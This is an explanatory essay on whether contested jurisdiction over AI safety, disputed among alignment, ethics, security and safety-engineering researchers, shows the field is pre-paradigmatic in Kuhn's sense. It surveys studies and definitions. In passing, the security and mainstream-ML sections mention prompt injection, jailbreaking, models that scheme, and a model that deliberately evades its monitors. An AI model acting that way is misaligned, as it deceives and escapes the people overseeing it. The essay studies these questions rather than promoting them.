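# Whether contested jurisdiction over AI safety signals scientific immaturity

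## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

AI safety is research that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide to a future system escaping human control, and researchers disagree about how much of that range belongs to the field. Alignment researchers, machine learning researchers, AI ethicists, security specialists and safety engineers work on parts of the field. They often claim the same problems as their own, and sometimes don't count one another's work as AI safety.

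Some people see this dispute as a sign that AI safety is scientifically immature. They reason that members of a mature science know what they are studying, so a field whose members cannot agree on its boundaries is presumably not yet mature. Borrowing from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a historian and philosopher of science, they often call AI safety "pre-paradigmatic". Others reply that statisticians and doctors have disputed boundaries for decades while working in fields that most people regard as established.

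### The fields involved

AI safety has no agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a wide one, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They suspect that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but they also cite papers and mission statements from the same community that read as though the field dealt only, or mainly, with catastrophes from future systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which counts research papers by topic, warns that its figures for the field are imprecise because there is "no objective definition of AI safety research".

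AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In a standard small example of misalignment, a developer rewards a program for points in a video game, and the program finds a way to collect points without playing the game properly. People use this term loosely too. Chin, in a newcomer's guide on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, writes that people often say "AI safety" when they mean alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a Singapore AI Safety Institute document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment in its glossary in much the same way as above, but notes that other authors use "non-equivalent definitions" of the glossary's terms.

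AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems. It overlaps with alignment because both deal with human values, but researchers in the two fields tend to explain failures differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a safety researcher tends to trace a failure to a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher tends to trace it to the institutions and data that carried an old injustice into the system, and also asks whose values the objective represented.

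Mainstream machine learning is the much larger field around AI safety and AI ethics. Its researchers build systems that learn from data and try to make them perform better, usually on shared tests. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 (about 6 percent) on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics and 609 covered both. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in these subjects, so the share in machine learning at large is probably lower.

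Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment differs from mainstream AI mainly in what researchers try to show. Mainstream researchers report average performance and might consider a 99.9 percent success rate excellent, while alignment researchers have to worry about the remaining 0.1 percent, which could include a disaster. Some work does move between the two fields, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and is now standard practice across the industry. A rough count in *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

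### Kuhn's terms and two from sociology

A paradigm here means a concrete scientific achievement that a research community accepts as the model for its further work. (Kuhn also used the word more loosely, for everything such a community shares.) One of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is Antoine Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Lavoisier weighed what went into a reaction and what came out, and later chemists could approach new reactions the same way. An exemplar is a solved problem of this kind that newcomers learn from and practitioners use as a pattern for solving others.

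Normal science is Kuhn's name for research that takes a field's foundations as given and solves the puzzles they define. He compares the researcher to someone solving a crossword, who expects the puzzle to have an answer, has a fair idea of what an answer looks like, and blames failure on their own lack of skill.

In a pre-paradigmatic field, rival schools still disagree about the foundations, including methods, theories and sometimes what kinds of thing exist, and there is no achievement that nearly everyone accepts. Members of these schools spend much of their energy arguing with one another. Progress is possible but slow. On Kuhn's account, the period ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that members of the other schools join it.

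The two remaining terms come from sociologists. Jurisdiction, as Andrew Abbott uses the word, is a group's recognised claim to control a kind of work or a set of problems. For example, a person in despair over a failing marriage might once have gone to a priest and might now go to a therapist. The clergy and therapists disputed which of them should deal with unhappiness. Abbott's work covers this shift, and a review of his book, *The system of professions*, cites it as a case of one profession taking over work from another.

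Boundary-work is the effort to draw a line between one's own field and others to gain or defend authority and resources. The term goes back to Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), a study of how scientists distinguish themselves from people they regard as pretenders. A researcher who tells a funder that a rival proposal "isn't really AI safety" may be doing boundary-work, whether or not the remark is true.

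### The argument in premise form

With these terms the claim becomes a short argument:

1. The borders of AI safety are unsettled.
2. A field with unsettled borders has no paradigm.
3. So AI safety has no paradigm.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. The first is hard to deny, since researchers cannot agree on a definition of AI safety and the people who count safety papers say so, but the second is in question.

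Some people call AI safety pre-paradigmatic for reasons other than its contested jurisdiction. Chin's reason is that researchers have no universally agreed description of the alignment problem. *Pre-paradigmatic*, from Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of what an agent is, gives a similar reason: researchers lack a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though they broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. Both claims are about the field's foundations, so they could be correct even if the argument from contested jurisdiction failed, and refuting premise 2 would not show that AI safety has a paradigm.

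Premise 2 can also be read in two ways. On the strict reading, no field with a paradigm has unsettled borders, so one clear counterexample refutes it. A more charitable reading is that unsettled borders make it more likely that a field lacks a paradigm. One or two counterexamples cannot refute this version, because it depends on how often fields with a paradigm also have border disputes.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of fields without a paradigm have open border disputes. If only 30 percent of fields with a paradigm have them, finding one triples the odds that a field lacks a paradigm, and an observer who started at 50 percent should move to 75 percent. If 80 percent of fields with a paradigm have them, the odds rise by only an eighth, and the same observer should move to about 53 percent. Border disputes would then be almost useless as a sign that a field lacks a paradigm,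 even though most fields without one have them.

### Three kinds of dispute

"Border dispute" is a loose phrase, and it covers quarrels that have rather different implications.

A scope dispute is a disagreement over which work counts as part of a field. In AI safety, the usual example is research on algorithmic bias. It fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety because bias is a harm and the research aims to reduce it. But they argue that, in practice, safety researchers often treat this work as marginal or as someone else's subject.

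An authority dispute is a disagreement over who has the right to do the work, judge it or advise on it. Suppose a developer reports that its model behaves as intended and is therefore safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contains an objection from safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep engineered systems from injuring people. Safety engineers distinguish what a system must do from what it must do to be safe, since a machine can work as designed and still hurt someone. On this view, AI developers have conflated the two and so avoided the safety question. If that is right, it seems to follow that the developer's report does little to show that the model is safe, and that officials should ask people with different training.

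A standards dispute is a disagreement over what would count as a good result or a solved problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that researchers can disagree even about whether it is good to reduce hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. A researcher who calls a model aligned when it reliably does its task would count fewer hallucinations as progress. One who worries that a capable system might one day take control could object to the same change, at least without countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent and perhaps better at evading oversight.

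Real disputes mix the three kinds. The safety engineers' objection, for example, is also partly about scope, since it includes the claim that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. The distinction still matters for the argument because the standards dispute is much closer than the other two to what Kuhn had in mind. In his account, an exemplar gives researchers, among other things, a standard for judging proposed solutions. Researchers who cannot agree on that standard lack a shared exemplar to that extent. Researchers who fully agree on it could still disagree about whether bias research belongs in their conference or which of them should brief a minister.

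### Three meanings of "mature"

The word "mature" also has several meanings. It can mean that a field has institutions, such as journals, training programmes, professional bodies and a settled role in public decisions. It can mean that the field's members agree on foundations, which is Kuhn's sense, or that the field delivers results other people can rely on. Fields often develop all three together, but they don't have to.

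AI evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has gained a good deal of authority without enough knowledge to support it. Regulations and company commitments require developers to assess risks, and the results can decide whether a system that cost billions of dollars goes into use. Yet the Singapore document calls evaluation an "immature field" and reports that laboratory tests still predict real-world behaviour poorly. In work on child safety and image-based abuse, knowledge is ahead of the institutions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in the same document, describes the science there as "comparatively mature" and attributes much of the remaining difficulty to standardisation and adoption.

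A field can also agree on its foundations without having reliable results, or the reverse. Kuhn counted Aristotle's analysis of motion as a paradigm, and scholars worked from it for centuries, but physicists have since abandoned it. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, and the vaccine protected people for decades before physicians agreed that germs cause infectious disease.

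So even if premise 2 is true, the argument can show only that AI safety is immature in Kuhn's sense. An official who hears that AI safety is "immature" is likely to take it as a warning about the field's results, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Why the answer matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's borders matter in practice because they affect whom governments consult as experts, which colleagues researchers read and work with, and which projects count as priorities. The borders also affect funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats AI governance as one track within the field, with funding that rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The Singapore contributors limit their priorities to technical research and exclude policy research. A funder who used the first account to define the field would consider different applicants from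 a funder who used the second.

The answer also bears on whether researchers should try to close the field's borders, and existing proposals disagree. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms and on catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they think AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Jha and colleagues suggest separate conferences and reviewer pools for different ideals of alignment, so that referees judge work by the standard it was trying to meet. Even if unsettled borders are a sign that a field lacks a paradigm, settling them may not help to produce one, because a sign of a condition need not be its cause. If established sciences function well with unsettled borders, there is less reason to settle them, and closing them early could shut out people whose work turns out to matter. Chin suggests that the field's many rival statements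 of the alignment problem may be useful, because researchers who start from different problems will together cover more of the ways things could go wrong.

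## Who disputes the borders of AI safety, and over what?

AI ethicists, machine learning researchers, security specialists and safety engineers have each long disagreed with AI safety researchers about the field's borders. AI safety researchers also disagree with one another about how much the field covers. This complicates the other disputes, because an outsider's complaint often depends on which version of AI safety they have in mind.

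### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety widely, as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and call this definition the "Safety Conception". They argue that researchers tend to profess this definition while applying a narrower one. Philosophers distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, from the "operative" concept, which determines how they sort cases. For example, a researcher might sincerely say that AI safety covers all harms from AI, then leave every paper on bias off a reading list for newcomers.

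Their evidence comes mostly from definitions and mission statements. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, describes the problem as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. That fits the Safety Conception. The people who run the Alignment Forum, however, say they created it mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. One Wikipedia article combines the two views. Its opening definition covers accidents and misuse of any size, but it adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). Quotations like these show that prominent people use the narrower concept, but not how common it is across the field.

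Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise two trends. One is the "Catastrophic Conception", which treats AI safety as dealing only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. The other is the "Engineering Conception", which treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so that a project belongs to the field only if it uses engineering methods.

They object to the Catastrophic Conception because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to large harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They also think the narrow definition encourages gatekeeping. If two teams run similar experiments on a current model, either could present its work as AI safety by claiming that the results will carry over to more capable systems, but in practice the people who make that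 claim are those who already worry about catastrophe.

One objection to the Engineering Conception is that it excludes work the field regards as central. Engineering methods help little in deciding whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, or in designing a licensing scheme for models trained with a lot of computing power.

Some of AI ethics would stay outside AI safety even if everyone adopted the Safety Conception's wide definition. Research on compensating people whom an AI system has already harmed, or on whether a company's power over the public is legitimate, may not aim to reduce harm.

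The weakest part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case seems to be the practical argument. They compare three imagined research communities and conclude that the one that ranks projects purely by expected reduction in harm would reduce harm the most. This is close to true by stipulation, but real funders and reviewers who adopted the wide definition might not rank projects this way, since they might favour harms that are easy to measure. A community that specialises in catastrophic risk might be worth having for that reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a related worry by saying that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it had more merit than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't. Someone who thinks that it does will probably resist the wide definition. Much of this dispute over scope therefore rests on a disagreement that no definition can settle, about which harms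 deserve the most effort.

### AI ethics

The same disagreement about priorities divides safety researchers from AI ethicists. Roytburg and Miller identify one argument from each side. Ethicists make the "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely but extreme future risks takes money, talent and public concern away from harms that people, many of them in marginalised groups, already suffer. Critics of AI ethics, arguing from an engineering perspective, make the "scoping argument" that its recommendations are too hard to implement. For example, a developer cannot work out from a call for justice what to change in a training run.

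The distraction argument is mainly about scope, meaning what should be on the agenda. It also involves authority, since whoever sets the agenda tends to advise governments. The scoping argument is about standards, meaning what would count as a useful result.

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. Their twelve venues were four general AI and machine learning conferences, five venues for research on language, and three specialist conferences on ethics, fairness, and secure and trustworthy machine learning. They wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then gave each of the 6,442 papers left after filtering a score:

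score = safety keywords matched ÷ (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means a paper is purely safety, 0 means purely ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Each author gets a score calculated the same way from all of their papers in the collection. The 4,564 authors with at least two papers form a network that links any two who have written together.

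They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors from the same group. To study the bridges between the groups, they traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors carried 88.1 percent of these chains. (Their abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the bridges to 5 percent of *papers*, but the table behind it counts authors.) Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent could reach each other within five co-author links, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. They conclude that the divide is structural and that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people.

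These results call for caution, partly because the keywords presuppose the border that the study sets out to measure. "Jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, is on the safety list, and "hate speech" is on the ethics list. A paper on jailbreaking a model into producing hate speech therefore counts as mixed, although it may address a single problem. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model that did the second round of filtering that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety, which takes a side in the dispute with security. Two graduate researchers reviewed the keyword lists, and human annotators agreed with the language model on more than 90 percent of a sample of 120 decisions. But these checks mostly show that Roytburg and Miller applied their definitions consistently, and they acknowledge that different definitions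 could give different numbers.

A more serious problem is that 51.0 percent of the authors in the network are mixed, while only 27.0 percent are purely safety and 22.0 percent purely ethics. These figures are hard to reconcile with two isolated communities, although some authors may be mixed only because of a stray keyword, since one match is enough. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. But by their definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Any link between the groups must involve a mixed author, so the calculation must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. Co-authors also share the keywords of their joint papers, which makes them more likely to get the same label whether or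 not they prefer to collaborate within their own field.

Their network of papers, which links two papers if they share an author, avoids this last problem because a paper's label doesn't depend on who wrote it. In this network, 71.2 percent of links stay within a group, and for safety papers alone, 46.5 percent do. With two groups of similar size, roughly half of random links would stay within a group, so the separation appears real but milder than the headline suggests.

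The figures on bridges look even less remarkable next to the study's own baselines. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains. Almost all of the concentration, then, comes from the fact that a few people in the network have a great many co-authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors broke every chain that ran through the top 1 percent, but it did the same with shuffled labels. And only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, which is fewer than the 16.9 percent for pairs that cross the divide. (Pairs of safety researchers managed 23.6 percent.)

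The study's main weakness is that it doesn't compare these fields with another pair. Researchers usually write with people who work on the same topic, so a similar analysis of, say, computer vision and speech recognition might also find that most collaborations stay on one side, and nobody would take that as a sign that either field was immature. But the study may also understate how separate some alignment researchers are, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where they publish much of their work.

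In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) separated AI ethics papers from AI safety papers by venue and institution instead of by keyword. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and other individual researchers. They then classified the risks and remedies each paper discusses.

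AI ethicists and AI safety researchers both worry that nobody understands how models reach their outputs, that benchmarks are misleading, and that governance is inadequate. They often differ in method. Ethicists frequently involve affected people in designing or assessing a system, which safety researchers almost never do, while safety researchers are the only ones of the two who read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Even on a shared topic, the two groups may want different things. Ethicists tend to want explanations of a model's behaviour so that someone can be held accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. An explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant appeal might be useless to someone checking whether a model is deceptive. This looks like a standards dispute, partly hidden by the overlap in topics.

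Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the two groups can deal with their differences: attack each other's legitimacy, refuse to engage, share venues while talking past each other, or look for common ground while being open about what they still disagree on. The paper recommends the last of these. Researchers would pick a problem that both fields recognise, such as unreliable benchmarks, and work on it without first merging their institutions or agreeing on a philosophy. Roytburg and Miller also want shared benchmarks, but go further and propose joint conference tracks and mixed panels of reviewers.

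Bridging problems is the more modest proposal and probably the easier to carry out, but it depends on the overlaps being real. One author classified all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts, and two papers in the same category can address rather different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out funding, politics and moral outlook, though they concede that funding and outside interests may be the main causes of the hostility. They report that the language of the two fields has become more similar over the years, mostly because the language of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers, but they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike.

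### Mainstream machine learning

Machine learning researchers used to question whether alignment was a serious subject, but they now mostly dispute who should judge the work and by what standard. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the AI news site Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that this has changed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says the topic is now very popular with students, and applications to one well-known training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years.

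Much alignment research appears on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Critics see this as a way of avoiding outside scrutiny. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to this field ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Other critics compare research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts some 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They fear that a small, close-knit group who expect to find rogue behaviour will read too much into ambiguous results.

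Ahmed and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, call this group an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that help hold it together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still reading the papers that circulate on the forums. If this is typical, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who stay are partly those who agreed to begin with. The same could be said of most academic fields, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

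Safety researchers' main defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. He and others who expect very powerful systems within a few years do not think they can wait. Peer review in computer science also has other problems. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to a chatbot. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers online before review, so mainstream researchers don't fully meet the standard they hold safety researchers to.

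Speed can't be the whole explanation. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

Transformer's article relies on interviews and a few published complaints, so it is better evidence of what the two sides say than of how many people agree with each. The site discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), is a major funder of AI safety. This seems to give the site a reason to be lenient with the field, which makes the article's criticism somewhat more credible.

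Most of this is an authority dispute. The part about scheming is a standards dispute, since it concerns how much evidence a researcher needs before attributing a hidden goal to a model. The difference Navaie describes between judging a system by its average performance and judging it by its rarest failures is also a standards dispute. The distinction matters because safety researchers could submit every paper to a mainstream conference and still disagree with the reviewers about what the results show.

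### Security

Security specialists have a narrower complaint, that people use "safety" for problems that belong to security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

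Lin and colleagues use the example of a message from Alice to Bob to explain how protecting against accidents differs from protecting against attackers. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob computes the number again and notices if it doesn't match. An attacker can get past this check by changing the message and computing a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob know. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of risk need different tools and often different experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts malicious use of AI as a safety risk, and they object because they think this broad usage makes it harder to match the tools to the risk.

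Safety researchers can reply that they have worked on deliberate attacks for years. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list resistance to such attacks among the field's ordinary topics. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection, the most common type of remedy is work on robustness, which covers both attacks and merely unusual inputs. Moving all work on attacks to security would remove a good part of what AI safety researchers now do.

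The proposed line is also hard to apply in some important cases. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model obeys them. Lin and colleagues class this as a security problem, but they also say that poor alignment may make a model vulnerable by making it too trusting. The attack would then belong to one field and the weakness to the other. A model that deliberately evades its monitors is even harder to classify. The harm isn't accidental, as noise on a line is, but it also doesn't come from the hackers, criminals, governments or disloyal employees that Lin and colleagues have in mind as adversaries. A developer who faced such a model would probably want security tools, even though the problem is fundamentally one of alignment.

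This dispute is mainly about scope, and it is fairly mild. Lin and colleagues want the two groups to work together, and neither side seems to doubt that the other's problems are real. Lin and colleagues also note that people in aviation and nuclear power often distinguish safety from security. Older fields therefore also face the question of where one ends and the other begins, although they have had much longer to answer it.

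### Safety engineering

Safety engineers accuse AI safety researchers of taking the word "safety" without the methods that go with it. One version of this complaint, described in the previous section, is Heidy Khlaaf's objection that AI developers treat a system that works as intended as though it were safe. Roel Dobbe argues that developers should apply the lessons of safety science throughout a system's development and use. Laura Weidinger and colleagues go further. They would place both AI safety and AI ethics within a broad form of safety engineering that covers people and institutions as well as machines.

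Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain that engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Since engineers can rarely eliminate risk, someone has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers then often write a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and setting. On this view, it makes little sense to call a language model safe without saying what it's for. The same model might be acceptable for drafting advertisements but not for advising nurses on drug doses.

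Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that if "AI safety is safety engineering" means only that both fields aim to prevent harm, it adds nothing to the Safety Conception, and if it means that only work with engineering methods counts, it excludes the conceptual and policy research mentioned above. They add that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a machine that pursues its own goals. That is a fair point about the past, but engineering methods can be extended, and Fearnley and Habli cite recent attempts to write safety cases that address catastrophic risks from AI.

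The reply also does little to answer the more moderate engineers. Someone can think that a developer who claims a product is safe should state its purpose, list the hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and still think philosophers have a place in AI safety. This is chiefly an authority dispute, over whether people trained in safety engineering should judge such claims. It is also partly a standards dispute, because the engineers want a kind of argument that a high benchmark score doesn't provide.

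Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened, but don't argue for either side. They use the idea of "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to explain how words for harm come to cover more and more. Horizontal creep extends a word to new kinds of thing. "Bullying" once meant aggression between children and now includes behaviour between adults at work. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, as when people began to describe unintended or one-off acts as bullying.

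Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" in AI has crept both horizontally and vertically. It has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and human extinction. It has crept vertically from physical injury and severe psychological damage to ordinary emotional wellbeing, which some researchers now want to include in safety tests for chatbots. Fearnley and Habli think a wider concept encourages developers to look for harms they would otherwise miss and to specify which harms they mean, but can also overload the field. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

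Fearnley and Habli's account depends on where they start. If the history begins with safety engineering, bias and extinction are both later additions. But Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" as the name of a field to discussions in the mid-2000s about controlling future superintelligent machines. In that history, extinction was a concern from the beginning and everyday harms were added later. An engineer and an alignment researcher could therefore agree that the word has widened and each blame the other. Fearnley and Habli have good reasons for their starting point, including its use in industrial standards, but it can't show who has the better claim to the name. They also rely on chosen examples and don't measure how often people used the word in each sense over time.

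### What governments have decided

Governments have had to act before researchers agree on what AI safety covers. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents. In the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), the White House treated discrimination and bias as part of safety. In SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, California's legislators concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either definition of "safe" and fail the other.

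Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", something that several groups share loosely enough to cooperate on without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, brought together measures on civil rights, jobs and biological weapons, which different groups wanted for different reasons. If Wang is right, the border may stay open partly because the vagueness is useful, and not because researchers have failed to work out where it lies. One drawback is that the vagueness, Wang argues, also lets officials present competition with China as a safety matter.

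In 2025, two governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Fearnley and Habli note that Britain's AI Safety Institute had counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. In February, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

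These were decisions about scope, at least in Britain's case, and they can change which research gets public money. But they are weak evidence about the state of the science, because neither government was responding to a discovery about what AI safety is, and researchers have not necessarily adopted the new labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who collected their papers after the British change, still counted the AI Security Institute's work as AI safety.

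Officials can also take sides over who has authority on AI safety, even without meaning to. Suppose a government required AI companies to hire outside auditors before setting minimum standards for the audits. An alignment researcher, a security specialist and a safety engineer would probably look for different things, so the choice of auditor could determine what the companies had to show.

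## Does Kuhn's account of science support the claim?

Kuhn came to the idea of a paradigm by watching academics disagree. He had trained as a physicist, but he spent 1958–59 at a research centre where most of his colleagues were social scientists. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he recalls his surprise at how often they disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions. But astronomers and chemists seldom argued about them, which he attributed to the concrete achievements they shared and worked from.

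People cite Kuhn for the view that a field with unsettled borders has no paradigm, and his account gives that view some support. But he was writing about disagreements over problems and methods, which are closer to disputes over standards than to disputes over who owns a subject. He also never thought that natural scientists avoided such disagreements by agreeing on a definition of their field.

### How electricity got its paradigm

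Kuhn's fullest example, in the book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of electricity in the eighteenth century. In the first half of the century, nearly every important experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. They read one another's work and all drew on the idea that nature consists of particles in motion, but they disagreed about which electrical effects were basic.

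One group treated attraction and the production of electricity by friction as basic. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials, but struggled to explain many cases of attraction and repulsion.

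The confusion affected even what people wrote down. Chaff that flies to a rubbed glass rod will bounce off again, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention this, because the bounce seemed mechanical. Whether it counted as electrical was in effect a question of scope, and a better definition of "electricity" would not have answered it. Researchers generally accepted repulsion as an electrical effect only after further research.

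The third group believed electricity was a fluid, which gave them a reason to try bottling it. In the early 1740s at least two investigators independently produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin then set out to explain how the jar worked. He held that there was a single electrical fluid and that a charged body has more or less of it than usual. On this view, charging the jar adds fluid to one side of the glass and drives the same amount away from the other.

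Kuhn thinks the most effective argument for Franklin's theory of electricity was its success with the Leyden jar. The theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. But unlike its rivals, it dealt with nearly all the known effects about equally well, and the next generation of electricians adopted it.

Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take the foundations of their field for granted. They stopped restating first principles in every book and increasingly wrote articles for one another. They could choose a few effects and study them closely. People who had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary balances had found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found one because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. That belief told him which force to look for, and he built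 special apparatus to measure it.

In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps kept using everything Franklin's theory offered. A paradigm can apparently leave open a question as basic as what electricity consists of, as long as nobody needs the answer to do the next experiment.

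### A "more rigid definition of the field"

The passage that best supports the claim follows this case. When most of the next generation adopt a paradigm, according to *The Route to Normal Science*, the older schools gradually disappear. Some of their members convert, and the profession excludes those who keep their old views and ignores their work. "The new paradigm implies a new and more rigid definition of the field," Kuhn writes, and people who cannot fit their work to it must carry on alone or join some other group. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe at mid-century, lived to see himself almost the last of his school. Astrology was once an integral part of astronomy, but astrologers later carried on outside it.

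Two remarks elsewhere in the book arguably help the claim more, because they are about how fields relate. In the final chapter, Kuhn says different scientific communities very rarely investigate the same problems, and when they do, they share several major paradigms. In a postscript from 1969, he says the members of a scientific community see themselves, and others see them, as uniquely responsible for a set of goals and for training their successors. That is close to what Abbott means by jurisdiction. Several groups work on the problems of AI safety and none of them has this kind of recognition, so by these remarks AI safety does not look much like a mature science.

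### What the inference needs

Someone who relies on the passage about a rigid definition could argue as follows:

1. If a field has a paradigm, it has a rigid definition.
2. AI safety does not have a rigid definition.
3. So AI safety has no paradigm.

The first premise, that a field with a paradigm has a rigid definition, implies by contraposition that a field without a rigid definition has no paradigm. The argument is valid, so its critics have to dispute a premise.

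The first premise has to hold without exception. Kuhn states the remark about a rigid definition without qualification, but he hedges the others with words such as "ordinarily" and "very rarely", and he warns in the preface that his distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm is "much too schematic". If the premise is true only of most fields, the conclusion is at best probable, and we can't learn from Kuhn how probable it is. Timing is also a problem, because Kuhn can date the change in electricity only to within forty years, and a field's borders might take a while to settle after its members have accepted a paradigm.

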